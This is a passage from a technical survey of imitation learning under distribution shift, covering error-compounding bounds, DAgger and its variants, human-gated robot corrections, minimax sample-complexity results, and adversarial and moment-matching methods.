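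When the source drifts, the stable model moves too, and the extra loss from retraining grows with the total distance it moves. Lee and Zrnic simulated this with credit records of 30,000 people. A larger outside share made retraining worse when the outside source changed at random each round, but better when the source stayed fixed. Their model adds the two kinds of shift together, which suits a population in which only some people react to the bank, but suits driving less well because snow changes how far a steering mistake carries the car.

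### Bounds for the distribution a model induces

Retraining requires several deployments. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, ask instead how well one model, trained on source data, will do on the distribution that it brings about. Their upper limit is Ben-David and colleagues' inequality with the induced distribution as the target:

induced error of h ≤ source error of h + Δ(h) + λ(h).

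The bound has the same form, but Δ and λ now depend on h. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that one generally cannot compute the induced distribution without deploying the model. A second theorem bounds how far h is from the model with the lowest induced error, and it also requires the distribution that this unknown model would induce.

They also prove a lower bound on the model's error. Both the true labels and the model's predictions can shift between the source and induced distributions. If the labels shift more than the predictions, as measured by total variation distance, the model's error on at least one of the two distributions is at least half the difference between the shifts.

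This applies to the car that never returns, if it keeps driving straight once outside its lane. On average, it spends 36.6 percent of a run's steps outside, where the expert would steer back, so the distribution of correct actions shifts by 0.366 between the expert's states and the learner's. The distribution of the learner's own actions shifts by only 0.004. The learner's error must therefore be at least 18 percent on one of the two state distributions. That must be its own, since its error on the expert's states is 1 percent. Its actual error on its own states is 37 percent.

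Chen and colleagues derive a weaker bound that replaces the shift in predictions with the shift in inputs, and write that one can compute it without deploying the model. Both of its terms still depend on the induced distribution, so this is true only if one can predict how the distribution will respond to the model. The bound is also useless for imitation. When the right action in each state stays the same, the labels can never shift more than the states do, so the bound is zero or negative.

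For inputs that shift while their labels stay the same, the paper compares the best model on source data with the best model on induced data. The bound depends on the ratio of each input's frequency in the induced data to its frequency in the source data. The bound fails for the car because states outside the lane never appear in the demonstrations, which makes the ratio infinite there. Later theory about what demonstrations can guarantee also uses conditions that keep such a ratio finite.

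The bounds become usable once one has a model of the response, which for a driving policy amounts to a simulator. Chen and colleagues tested the bounds on simulated data and on more than 300,000 credit scores, using assumed rules for how people react. The models that did best on the source data did worse on the induced data than the best available model. The gaps were within the theoretical limits, though some of those limits were loose. Because the reactions were assumed, the tests cannot show whether real applicants would behave that way.

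### Stopping before the states diverge

Goel and colleagues obtain a guarantee by letting the policy stop. Their policy trains in one environment and acts in another, where the same actions may have different effects. The learner has records of an expert's states and actions in the training environment, but only of the same expert's states in the test environment. Dashcam footage from a new city is similar, since it shows the road but not the steering.

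The target in this setting is the expert's state distribution in the test environment, which does not depend on the learner. The learner's states match this distribution until the learner first disagrees with the expert. If the learner can stop before then, a guarantee on the expert's states also holds on the learner's.

For deterministic policies, the method keeps every available policy that matches all the demonstrations. It picks one of these to act and a few others as validators. The acting policy runs until it reaches a state where some validator would choose a different action. The expert's own policy would be the perfect validator, but the learner cannot tell which of the matching policies it is.

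A small set of validators can replace it. If K validators and one further policy are drawn independently from the same pool, then by symmetry the further policy has at most a 1/(K + 1) chance of disagreeing with the acting policy before any of the validators does. Goel and colleagues extend this argument to show that, for any tolerance, there is a way of drawing validators that keeps this chance within the tolerance for every policy that matches the demonstrations, including the expert's. The number of validators needed depends on the tolerance but not on the length of the run.

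With n demonstrations and n state-only test runs, the policy stops in only a small fraction of runs in the training environment. In the test environment, its cost before stopping exceeds the expert's cost over the same steps by only a small fraction of C, the largest possible total cost of a run. Apart from logarithmic factors, both fractions shrink as √(log N/n), where N is the number of available policies. The horizon T affects these bounds only through C, which can be as large as T if every step can cost 1.

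If the expert's policy is not among those the learner can choose, both fractions gain a term that grows with the square root of the chance that the best policy it can choose departs from the expert at least once in a run. That chance can be as large as T times the per-step error rate, so both fractions can again depend on the horizon.

These guarantees do not limit how often the policy stops in the test environment. A policy that stops at the first step has no excess cost, even though it does no work. Goel and colleagues can bound the stopping rate there only by adding the total variation distance between the expert's runs in the two environments to the bound. The method also needs recordings of the expert in the test environment, which may not exist before deployment.

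They tested an approximate version in five simulated tasks, with 30 demonstrations per task and an expert who took over whenever the policy stopped. The table shows what share of the performance gap between the cloned policy and the expert was closed by this handover.

| Task | Gap closed in the test environment | Runs stopped in the training environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 99.8% | 2.4% |
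| Crazy Climber | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | 51% | 1.6% |

In every task except Pendulum, a random set of validators did about as well as the carefully chosen one, so most of the benefit seems to come from stopping when validators disagree. Timing also mattered. When the simulated walker was shoved once at the start of a run, the method recovered none of the gap, because the later states looked like those in training and the validators disagreed little. In a variant of Space Invaders where the expert always took its most likely action, handing over late was worse than never handing over.

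## Training on the learner's own states

In 2010, most imitation learning was offline, with the learner training on a fixed set of demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell proposed two interactive methods in the same paper as the quadratic bound. In both, the expert gives the right action in states that the learner reaches, and a learned policy gradually replaces the expert's. A simpler method followed within a year, and robotics teams still use versions of it.

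### Forward training and SMILe

Forward training learns a separate policy for each step of a run. The first policy learns from the states at step 1, which don't depend on any policy. The learner runs it for one step, the expert gives the right action in each resulting state, and a second policy learns from those answers. The third policy learns from the states the first two produce, and so on up to step T. Each policy trains on the distribution of states it will meet in use, so a low training error means a low error in use.

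This takes T policies, and Ross and colleagues point out that the learner has to train them in order and cannot stop before the last one. One minute of ALVINN's driving would need 1,500 policies, and a task with no fixed end would need an unlimited number.

SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) uses the same randomized rule at every step, drawing one policy from a mixture that at first contains only the expert. In round n, a new policy learns to imitate the expert on the states that the current mixture reaches. The new policy then takes a share α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ of the probability from the expert, leaving the expert with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. When training ends, SMILe removes the expert and rescales the remaining shares to sum to 1.

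Each round changes the mixture only slightly, so the states it meets change only slightly too. On some classes of problems, this keeps the performance gap nearly proportional to T. But the proof uses an α of order 1/T² and a number of rounds of order T² log T. Ignoring constant factors, that's about 46,000 rounds for a run of 100 steps. The final mixture also contains policies of uneven quality and may draw a poor one at any step, so Ross and colleagues warn that the controller may be unstable.

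### Dataset aggregation

Ross and colleagues' own method is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which trains a single policy on all the data collected so far:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner fits a first policy to the recorded states and actions. This is behavioral cloning.
2. The current policy runs, and the learner records every state it visits.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those states.
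4. The learner adds these states and actions to the earlier data.
5. The learner trains a new policy on the whole collection and returns to step 2.

After N rounds, the learner keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

In step 2, the policy drives the car, and the expert labels each state the car reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The earlier car that never returns to its lane spends about 37 of its 100 steps outside it, and the expert labels each of those states with the turn that leads back. A policy that learns these turns makes about one mistake per run instead of 37, even if it is no more accurate inside the lane.

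The expert can also choose some of the actions during collection, with a probability β that falls from round to round. Without this help, early policies make so many mistakes that they may fill the data with states a better policy never visits. However, the expert's actions can also shift the distribution of collected states away from the learner's own, by a total variation distance of up to Tβ. For a run of 100 steps, this bound is informative only when β is below 1 percent. The guarantee requires the average of β over all rounds to approach zero. In the simplest version, the expert acts only in the first round.

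### Why DAgger is a no-regret method

Each new policy changes the states on which its error counts, so DAgger has no fixed target distribution. Ross and colleagues therefore use the theory of online learning, which makes no assumption about how the data change from round to round. In round i, the learner commits to a policy πᵢ and only afterwards sees the loss function ℓᵢ that scores it. The average regret after N rounds is

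γ_N = (1/N) × [ℓ₁(π₁) + … + ℓ_N(π_N)] − min over π of (1/N) × [ℓ₁(π) + … + ℓ_N(π)].

The first term is the learner's average loss, and the second is the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that γ_N falls to zero or below as N grows.

One such algorithm is follow-the-leader, which picks the policy with the lowest total loss over all earlier rounds. This is step 5 of DAgger. It has no regret if the loss is strongly convex. In round i, the newest data make up only 1/i of the collection, so under strong convexity they move the best policy by an amount of order 1/i. The total regret is at most the sum of the differences in loss that these moves cause. That sum grows like 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/N, or about log N, so the average regret over N rounds approaches zero as N grows.

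To apply this to imitation, let ℓᵢ(π) be the error of policy π on the states that πᵢ visits. Then ℓᵢ(πᵢ) is the error of πᵢ on its own states, which determines how well it works in use. Let ε_N be the lowest average error that any one available policy achieves over the states from all N rounds. By the definition of regret, the trained policies' errors on their own states average ε_N + γ_N. At least one policy does no worse than the average, so

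lowest error of any trained policy on its own states ≤ ε_N + γ_N.

If the expert chose some of the actions during collection, the bound has an extra term, which also shrinks as N grows. The method requires no model of the environment and no estimate of how far the states have drifted. Picking one of the N policies at random for each run gives the same guarantee on average.

With unlimited data in each round, γ_N falls to order 1/T after about T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Forward training needs a similar number of rounds, but DAgger has a complete policy after each one, so it can stop at any time. With only a few runs per round, the general proof requires on the order of T² rounds, though Ross and colleagues suggest that a sharper analysis could reduce this to about T.

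The learner minimises a convex substitute for the disagreement rate, such as the hinge loss, because that rate is not convex. The theorem's ε_N is the value of this substitute, which is never smaller than the true disagreement rate and can be well above it.

### Recoverability and the linear bound

A learner with low error on its own states rarely disagrees with the expert, but some disagreements add much more to the total cost than others. Recoverability, written u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always return a car to its normal path within a few steps, u is small however long the run is.

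Let ε now be the probability of disagreement on states from d(π̂), the learner's own distribution. Then

J(π̂) ≤ J(πᴱ) + uTε.

The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time.

1. Let Jₜ be the expected total cost when the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. Then J₀ is the expert's cost, J(πᴱ), and J_T is the learner's, J(π̂).
2. Compare Jₜ with Jₜ₋₁. In both cases the learner acts for the first t − 1 steps, so the states at step t come from dₜ(π̂). In both cases the expert acts from step t + 1 onwards. The only difference is who acts at step t.
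3. If the learner and the expert pick the same action at step t, the cost is the same. If they differ, the learner's action adds at most u. So Jₜ − Jₜ₋₁ ≤ u eₜ, where eₜ is the probability that they disagree at step t on the learner's states.
4. Adding up the T differences gives

J(π̂) − J(πᴱ) ≤ u(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T) = uTε.

The proof of the T²ε bound considers only the first mistake and assumes the worst case for every later step. When the learner trains on its own states, ε includes errors in the states that follow a mistake, so the proof can count each mistake separately.

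Together with the no-regret result, this implies that after about uT rounds, the best policy DAgger has found has a performance gap of at most uTε_N plus a constant. If u does not depend on T, this bound grows linearly with the horizon for a given ε_N.

The improvement depends on u, which can be as large as T. In the earlier example of the fork in the road, one wrong exit ruins the whole run, so u = T and uTε equals T²ε. The car can't leave the wrong road even if the expert labels every state on it.

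For the car in its lane, u is 1, because a wrong action adds one error and the expert then steers back without making another. A cloned policy that never steers back has an error rate of 0.37 on its own states, so the bound uTε is 37 wrong actions, which is also the true number. A small u therefore helps only if the policy also has a low error rate in the states it reaches.

DAgger's bound also replaces the error on the expert's states with ε_N, the lowest error that a single policy can achieve on all the collected states, including those that poor early policies reached. ε_N can be larger than the error on the expert's states. In driving, for example, it may be much harder to choose the right action in a ditch than on the road. Suppose that T = 100 and that the best available policy errs on 0.1 percent of the expert's states but on 5 percent of the collected ones. The cloning bound is then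 T²ε = 10, while DAgger's is 5u plus a constant, so DAgger's bound can be smaller only if u is below 2.

In a realizable problem with a deterministic expert, some available policy agrees with the expert in every state. But a misspecified learner may be unable to match the expert in the new states, however many labels it receives. The value of ε_N is also unknown before training because it depends on which states the successive policies visit.

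### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and on handwriting recognition. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, the policy steered a kart at a fixed speed around a track floating in space. Five times a second, it used a linear formula to compute a steering value from a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen. A person supplied the correct steering. DAgger and SMILe each ran for 20 rounds, with one lap of about 1,000 examples per round.

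DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. SMILe's policy, trained with α = 0.1, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. More laps by the human driver did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were very similar. Ross and colleagues compared the methods using equal amounts of data, so DAgger's advantage did not come from having more examples. However, the game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, so a single mistake does not ruin the rest of the lap.

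In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learned policy used features of the last few screens and its recent actions to decide which of four buttons to press. Ross and colleagues measured the average distance Mario travelled in randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Each method had 20 rounds of 5,000 examples.

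The cloned policy stopped improving as demonstrations accumulated, and Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its demonstrations did not show how to get free. DAgger's policies also got stuck at first, but the planner then labelled those states with the correct buttons to press. Mario's average distance was 2,980 when the planner acted only in the first round, and 3,030 when the planner's share of the actions halved each round. When that share fell by only 10 percent a round, the planner still chose about 14 percent of the actions in the last round, and learning was much slower.

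The handwriting task was to read about 6,600 words one letter at a time. Without the previous letter as an input, the program identified 82 percent of letters correctly. Training with the true previous letter raised this to 83.6 percent, and DAgger, which trained on the program's own guesses, reached 85.5 percent. The smaller gain makes sense because only a small part of the program's input depends on its earlier guesses.

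### Weighing mistakes by their later cost

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, which can produce bad policies. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of learning to drive near the edge of a cliff. After the car goes over the edge, the expert just goes straight, which is easy to imitate. A policy that drives off the cliff immediately can therefore have a very low rate of disagreement.

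The problem can arise even without this quirk. Suppose a slightly late turn adds 0.1 to the total cost and driving off the cliff adds 50. One policy makes ten late turns per run, which adds 1. Another drives off the cliff in one run out of ten, which adds 5 per run on average. The second policy disagrees with the expert only 0.1 times per run, so DAgger would choose it.

AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate) trains on costs instead. The current policy runs until a randomly chosen step, the learner tries an action, and the expert finishes the run. The cost from that step to the end is an estimate of the action's cost-to-go, which is the expected cost of taking the action and then following the expert. The learner adds this estimate to its data, trains a policy to choose actions with a low cost-to-go, and repeats.

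The proof of the linear bound allows each disagreement to add up to u to the total cost, while AggreVaTe estimates each action's cost-to-go. With a no-regret learner, the performance gap after many rounds is at most T times ε_class. Here ε_class is how much the cost-to-go of the best available policy exceeds that of the best action in each state, averaged over the collected states.

Ross and Bagnell note that AggreVaTe may need an entire run to get one estimate for a single state and action, whereas DAgger gets T labels from a run. They suggest using DAgger to reach a reasonable policy and then refining it with AggreVaTe.

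The expert's cost-to-go can also be far too low an estimate of the learner's. In another of Ross and Bagnell's examples, a short, narrow road runs between cliffs, and a longer road is safe. The expert takes the short road, but every policy the learner can represent will eventually fall off it. AggreVaTe still favours the short road, because it estimates costs as if the expert will drive the rest of the way. It can therefore miss a policy that would arrive safely by the long road. SEARN, the earlier method of Daumé and colleagues, avoids this problem by running the current policy onward to measure its cost, but the extra runs can be impractical in imitation learning.

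Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017) adapted AggreVaTe to deep neural networks in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*. Their version improves the policy by small gradient steps and does not need to store data from earlier rounds. In simulated robot control and sentence parsing, it matched the expert and sometimes did better when the expert was suboptimal. The learner can outperform the expert because training on costs lets it pick better actions than the expert's.

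The no-regret guarantee does not apply to these networks, because the loss is not convex in their weights. Sun and colleagues expect only that training will converge to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. DAgger has the same gap between theory and practice when the policy is a deep network.

### Human-gated corrections

A program can easily label every state a learner visits, but this is harder for a person. The person can label recorded states afterwards or steer while the policy drives. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains why the second method can produce bad labels. If the policy has full control, the driver turns the wheel and the car does not respond. If control switches at random between the driver and the policy, the car seems to respond late. People rely on feedback when they steer, so they may overcorrect or change their habits, in which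 case the labels no longer show how they normally drive.

In their method, human-gated DAgger, the policy drives until the human driver judges that the car is in an unsafe state. The driver then takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control to the policy. The method adds only the driver's actions during takeovers to the training data. Safety in training depends on the driver, so Kelly and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for tasks where a person cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

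Kelly and colleagues compared three methods on a two-lane road with parked cars to weave between. Each method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labels and received up to 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, DAgger became unstable in the later rounds as the policy gained more control. They suspect that the apparent delay had made the driver's labels worse.

On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times and collided once. DAgger's policy left the road once and collided once, and HG-DAgger's policy never left the road or collided. The first two policies each drove only about a kilometre, and Kelly and colleagues caution that there was too little driving for strong statistical conclusions.

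Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to estimate when a policy is unreliable. The policy consisted of several neural networks, and the spread of their outputs measured its uncertainty. The researchers set a threshold at the average uncertainty in the last quarter of takeovers. Simulated runs that began below the threshold had a collision rate 12 times lower, and a rate of leaving the road 20 times lower, than runs that began above it.

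Human gating also weakens the connection to the theorem. States where the driver did not intervene get no labels, and the states during a takeover result from the driver's actions instead of the learner's. Low error on these data therefore does not guarantee low error on d(π̂), which the uTε bound requires.

### Corrections for robots in 2025 and 2026

Many robotics teams now use human-gated corrections, mostly for vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *RePO-VLA* (2026) describes its version as "DAgger-style", because the expert supplies a corrected ending to a failing run instead of labeling every state.

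The table gives a sense of the gains by showing average results on real robots, before and after corrections, for five systems from 2026: *Learning from Fleet Experience*, *Recova*, *EgoSteer*, *FlowDAgger* and *Pixel-UMI*.

| System | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Five, including folding clothes and packing a phone | 36.3% success | 81.0% success |
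| *Recova* | Four, including stacking rings and packing a pencil box | 23.8% success | 77.5% success |
| *EgoSteer* | Manipulation with dexterous hands | 22.5% success | 62.5% success |
| *FlowDAgger* | Eight, including packing a toolbox | 48% success | 77% success |
| *Pixel-UMI* | Folding a box and hanging up a jacket | 6.8% of the task | 79.8% of the task |

Some of these gains took little human effort. The corrections for *EgoSteer* took a total of 8.3 hours. *FlowDAgger* used only five to twenty corrected runs per task, and ten runs raised success at packing a toolbox from 13 to 80 percent. In *Pixel-UMI*, average progress rose from 50.7 percent after the first round to 79.8 percent after the second. Each round let the robot get further into the task, so the next corrections covered later failures. This resembles forward training, which also works from the start of a run to its end.

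A corrected policy has also been trained on more data, so a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from training on the learner's own states. *Training in Deployment* (2026) compares a corrected policy with one that received additional offline data instead. Across four real tasks, the corrected policy completed more of the work. In *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), neither of two models could fold a garment after training on demonstrations alone, and corrections substantially improved both. The benefit of further corrections depended on the task and on what the existing data covered.

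Teams differ on which parts of a corrected run to keep. Kelly and colleagues kept only the human takeovers. *Pixel-UMI* reached 79.8 percent progress by training on whole corrected runs, compared with 69.8 percent for takeovers alone. But a whole run includes the actions that led to the failure, and *RePO-VLA* warns against treating those as the expert's. *Training in Deployment* keeps both the human's and the policy's actions and labels each segment by its source. On a bit-insertion task, this worked better than using only the human segments or leaving out the labels.

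Human corrections also fall short of the ideal expert assumed in the theory. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real interventions and found that people step in when a robot's progress stalls, and that their corrections are often suboptimal. A policy that copies these corrections can learn their flaws.

One remedy is to judge actions by their results. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, combined human corrections with the robot's own runs. They trained a second network, a value function, to predict how long the robot still needed to finish the task. The policy then learned from all the data, with each action labelled by whether it had improved the predicted outcome. Like AggreVaTe, the method judges actions by the costs that follow, but its value function reflects the behaviour in the collected data instead of the expert's alone. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled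 the rate at which the robot completed tasks and roughly halved the failure rate, and one robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight.

Operators usually need to intervene less as policies improve. On one task in *Recova*, people took over in seven of eight runs in the first round of training and in none of seven in the fourth. *Mulligan* (2026) collected corrections while the robots did useful work. With an operator supervising, the robots completed 98 percent of 1,009 runs. However, a falling takeover rate does not prove that a robot can work alone, because the operator decides when to step in.

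Other systems try to use operators' time more efficiently. The robots in *ARMADA* (2025) detect their own failures and call for help, so one person can supervise several. Their share of human control fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius, an earlier correction method. In *RoboPrompt* (2026), the operator gives occasional steering hints instead of taking full control. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) uses software agents to find failures and work out corrections, because human corrections are expensive to collect across many tasks.

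In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, training with human corrections from a single robot could make the policy worse on the harder tasks, possibly because it overfitted to one robot and one operator. Larger fleets improved the results, but the gains levelled off on two tasks and partly reversed on a third, perhaps because operators had too many robots to watch. The corrected policies had an average success rate of 81.0 percent, about the same as the 80.6 percent that human operators achieved when they controlled the robots themselves.

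The same team then stopped collecting corrections. Up to 96 robots attempted the tasks, while people only reset the scene and recorded whether each attempt succeeded. The learner copied actions from the successful runs, with extra weight on moments that resembled the lead-up to a failure. This raised average success to 97.3 percent over 120 trials per task on two robots that had supplied no training data. With smaller fleets, the method could make the policy worse, perhaps because there were too few successful runs to cover the different ways of failing.

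## What demonstrations, simulators and live experts can each guarantee

In 2020, most theorems about imitation each covered a single algorithm. Ross and Bagnell's theorem bounds the performance gap of cloning by T²ε for a given error rate ε. It does not establish how small ε can get with n demonstrations, or whether a different algorithm could avoid the quadratic dependence on T.

The known examples did not settle this either. At the earlier fork in the road, a policy that takes the wrong exit in 10 percent of runs loses T²ε, but a single demonstration teaches the right exit. Rajaraman and colleagues raised the same objection to Ross and Bagnell's example, where cloning matches the expert perfectly after one demonstration. They asked instead how well any algorithm can do with n demonstrations. Over the next two years, researchers worked out how the answer changes when the learner also has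 a simulator or a live expert.

### Minimax bounds

A minimax bound describes the best worst-case guarantee that any algorithm can achieve. Each algorithm's worst-case gap is its performance gap on the problem where it does worst. The minimax gap is the smallest worst-case gap across all algorithms.

Proving an upper bound on the best achievable worst-case error takes one algorithm with a guarantee on every problem, while proving a lower bound takes a bad problem for every possible algorithm. If the two bounds agree up to a constant factor, no algorithm can improve the guarantee by more than that factor without further assumptions. An algorithm may still do much better than the bound on an ordinary problem.

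Rajaraman and colleagues studied problems with a finite set S of states, where |S| is the number of states. Knowing the expert's action in one state doesn't help the learner predict the right action in another. The right action can also change from one step to the next, so the learner needs to see each state at each step.

### What n demonstrations guarantee

If the expert is deterministic, cloning copies its action in every state that the demonstrations contain at a given step, so it can err only in states they lack at that step. If the expert visits a state with probability p at some step, all n demonstrations miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The state therefore adds at most p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected error rate at that step.

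Common states are almost certain to be in the data, and extremely rare ones hardly matter. The largest contribution comes from p = 1/(n + 1), where it is just under 0.37/n. Adding this up over all the states gives an expected ε of at most 0.37|S|/n. By the T²ε theorem, the expected performance gap is then at most

0.37 |S|T²/n.

With 50 states and 100 steps, keeping this limit below 1 takes about 184,000 demonstrations. With 200 steps it takes four times as many.

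Rajaraman and colleagues found that an expert who acts at random can be copied almost as well as a deterministic one, even though estimates of the action probabilities improve only with the square root of n. A policy that reproduces the recorded frequency of each action performs as well in expectation as one that repeats the first recorded action in each state. That first action is a random draw from the expert's policy, so on average the learner loses nothing in states it has seen. The gap between learner and expert is of order |S|T² log n/n, which is larger than for a deterministic expert only by a factor of log n.

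### Rare states and irreversible mistakes

The matching lower bound comes from a problem with many rare states and one trap. Suppose a car is usually on an ordinary stretch of road, but at each step it may meet one of 50 rare road signs, each with probability 1/(n + 1). It can react to a sign in two ways. The right reaction takes it to another randomly chosen situation, while the wrong one puts it in a ditch for the rest of the run, with a penalty of 1 per step.

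About 37 percent of the signs are missing from the demonstrations at any given step, and the learner can only guess what to do when it meets one of them. With 10,000 demonstrations and 100 steps, it guesses wrong at about 0.09 percent of steps and loses about 4.5 per run on average. The chance of being in the ditch by step t is of order |S|t/n, and summing this over T steps gives an expected loss of order |S|T²/n. No algorithm can avoid this loss, because the data contain nothing about the missing signs.

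A live expert does not help here. If the learner follows the expert's advice, the run is just another demonstration. If it ignores the advice, the car goes into the ditch and the learner learns nothing more about the signs. So n runs with a live expert give the learner no more information than n demonstrations, and DAgger cannot beat cloning in the worst case. However, *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that one version of DAgger needs no more data than cloning, even when mistakes are irreversible.

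### Known dynamics

The result changes if the learner knows the dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state after each action. An accurate simulator approximates this knowledge. With this knowledge, the learner in the ditch example could work out which reaction leads to the ditch and avoid it, because no demonstration contains a ditch.

Rajaraman and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called Mimic-MD:

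1. Split the demonstrations at random into two halves.
2. In every state that appears in the first half, copy the expert's action.
3. In the second half, find the runs that reach a state missing from the first half. From that point on, count how often they visit each state and take each action.
4. Choose the learner's remaining actions so that its own runs have the same frequencies after reaching an unfamiliar state. Because the learner knows the dynamics, it can compute these frequencies for any policy without running it.

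The learner can lose performance only after reaching an unfamiliar state, which happens in a fraction q of the expert's runs, where q is at most of order |S|T/n. Estimating how often those runs visit each state gives a total error of order √(|S|q/n) at each step. Putting in q and adding up T steps gives a performance gap of order

|S|T^(3/2)/n.

The square root of T appears because the learner estimates frequencies only for the few runs that reach states missing from the demonstrations. Matching the frequencies of all runs would give q = 1 and a gap of order T√(|S|/n).

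Knowing the dynamics cannot entirely remove the dependence on T. Suppose that each run stays on one of many roads and that the learner starts on a road missing from the data. It cannot tell which action is right, so it incurs loss at all T steps. The gap is then of order |S|T/n.

That left a factor of √T between the two bounds. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proves that an error of order T^(3/2)/n is unavoidable with three or more states, so Mimic-MD's error grows with the horizon at the best possible rate. It also proves that Mimic-MD can be run efficiently, which the 2020 paper had left open. If the learner knows that the expert is optimal, an efficient algorithm achieves error that grows linearly in T on the problems used to prove this lower bound. Without known dynamics, the worst-case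 error is the same even if the expert is optimal.

### A live expert and recoverable mistakes

DAgger often beats cloning in practice, although it has no advantage in the worst case. Its advantage depends on recoverability, u, which is the most that one mistake can add to the total loss if the expert then takes over. In the ditch example, u is as large as T, but a human driver can usually correct a mistake quickly, which keeps u small.

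The 2011 theorem gives a gap of uTε, where ε is the error on the learner's own states, but it does not bound the number of runs needed to make ε small. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) shows that after n runs with a live expert, a no-regret learner can reduce its expected error on its own states to order |S|/n. Its performance gap is then of order u|S|T/n, and no learner can do better once n is at least |S|T.

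Recoverability does not help a learner that has only demonstrations. To prove this, Rajaraman and colleagues added a single action that gets the car out of the ditch. A live expert can show the learner this action, but no demonstration contains it. If there are at least T possible actions, an offline learner has a substantial chance of never finding the right one, and its gap is still of order |S|T²/n. The example needs that many actions because, with only a few, a policy that acted at random in the ditch would soon get out.

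The table compares these guarantees for 50 states, 100 steps, 100,000 runs and u = 2, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

| What the learner has | Order of the gap | Value in the example | Effect of doubling T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only, even if mistakes are recoverable | \|S\|T²/n | 5 | × 4 |
| Live expert, irreversible mistakes | \|S\|T²/n | 5 | × 4 |
| Demonstrations and known dynamics | \|S\|T^(3/2)/n | 0.5 | × 2.8 |
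| Live expert, recoverable mistakes | u\|S\|T/n | 0.1 | × 2 |

All these rates apply to a learner that must work out the right action for each step separately. In the same paper, Rajaraman and colleagues show that linear policies that share their parameters across steps can achieve linear growth from demonstrations alone.

### Adversarial imitation

Engineers used simulators for imitation learning before these theorems were proved. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a discriminator to tell the learner's states and actions from the expert's, and trains the policy to make them indistinguishable. The policy has to run in the environment or a simulator during training, but the expert doesn't have to provide anything beyond the original demonstrations.

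Xu and colleagues proved that the performance gap of this method grows linearly with the effective horizon, while the gap for cloning grows quadratically. If the learner's distribution of states and actions is within total variation distance δ of the expert's, the learner's average cost per step is at most δ higher, so the gap over T steps is at most Tδ. Their theorem uses other measures of distance, which adds a square root to the bound.

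This linear bound uses a different error from the one in T²ε. For the earlier car that errs at 1 percent of steps and never returns to its lane, δ is 0.372, so Tδ is 37.2, which equals its expected number of wrong actions. The linear bound doesn't mean the same policy makes fewer errors, because δ already includes the harm from drifting. The benefit comes from training, where a discriminator that evaluates the car outside its lane can push the policy to return, while cloning never trains on those states.

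The discriminator also has to be neither too simple nor too complex. A discriminator that gives every input the same score cannot distinguish between any two policies, while a very flexible one can fit chance features of a small set of demonstrations.

Rajaraman and colleagues objected that this analysis implicitly assumes known dynamics, so it compares a learner that has a simulator to one that doesn't. They also noted that its error bound shrinks as 1/√n, while cloning's shrinks faster, as 1/n. Xu and colleagues had already cautioned that their result did not mean GAIL was better overall.

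### Moment matching

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) analyses GAIL together with a family of related methods. A moment is the average of some function of the states and actions in a run, such as the share of steps a car spends outside its lane. The learner does not know the true cost function, but if it matches the expert's moments for every function that could be the cost, it also matches the expert's total cost.

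They describe training as a game in which the learner picks a policy and a discriminator picks the function on which the learner and the expert differ most. If ε is the largest average difference per step that remains, the performance gap depends on what the learner matches:

| What the learner matches | What it needs | Order of the gap | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step functions, on its own runs | Demonstrations and a simulator | Tε | GAIL |
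| Cost-to-go, on the expert's states | Demonstrations | T²ε | Behavioral cloning |
| Cost-to-go, on its own states | A simulator or real runs, and a live expert | uTε | DAgger, AggreVaTe |

In the earlier example of the fork in the road, T = 100 and the car takes the wrong exit in 10 percent of runs, so the average error on the expert's states is 0.001. In a simulator, the discriminator can detect that the car spends about 10 percent of all steps on the wrong road, so the error is about 0.1. T²ε with the first error and Tε with the second both give a gap of about 10, but the simulator makes the full size of the problem visible during training.

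A simulator does not make irreversible mistakes easier to avoid. When a mistake is irreversible, the learner may have to keep its rate of wrong actions down to about ε/T to hold the moment error at ε. Swamy and colleagues therefore conclude that neither a simulator nor a live expert fully solves problems where u grows with T.

Searching for a good policy can also be much harder with a simulator. If there are two actions at each of 100 steps and every sequence of actions leads somewhere different, a learner matching whole runs may have to search among 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) runs. If it can instead choose the action for each step separately, on a fixed set of states, it has only 200 options to consider.

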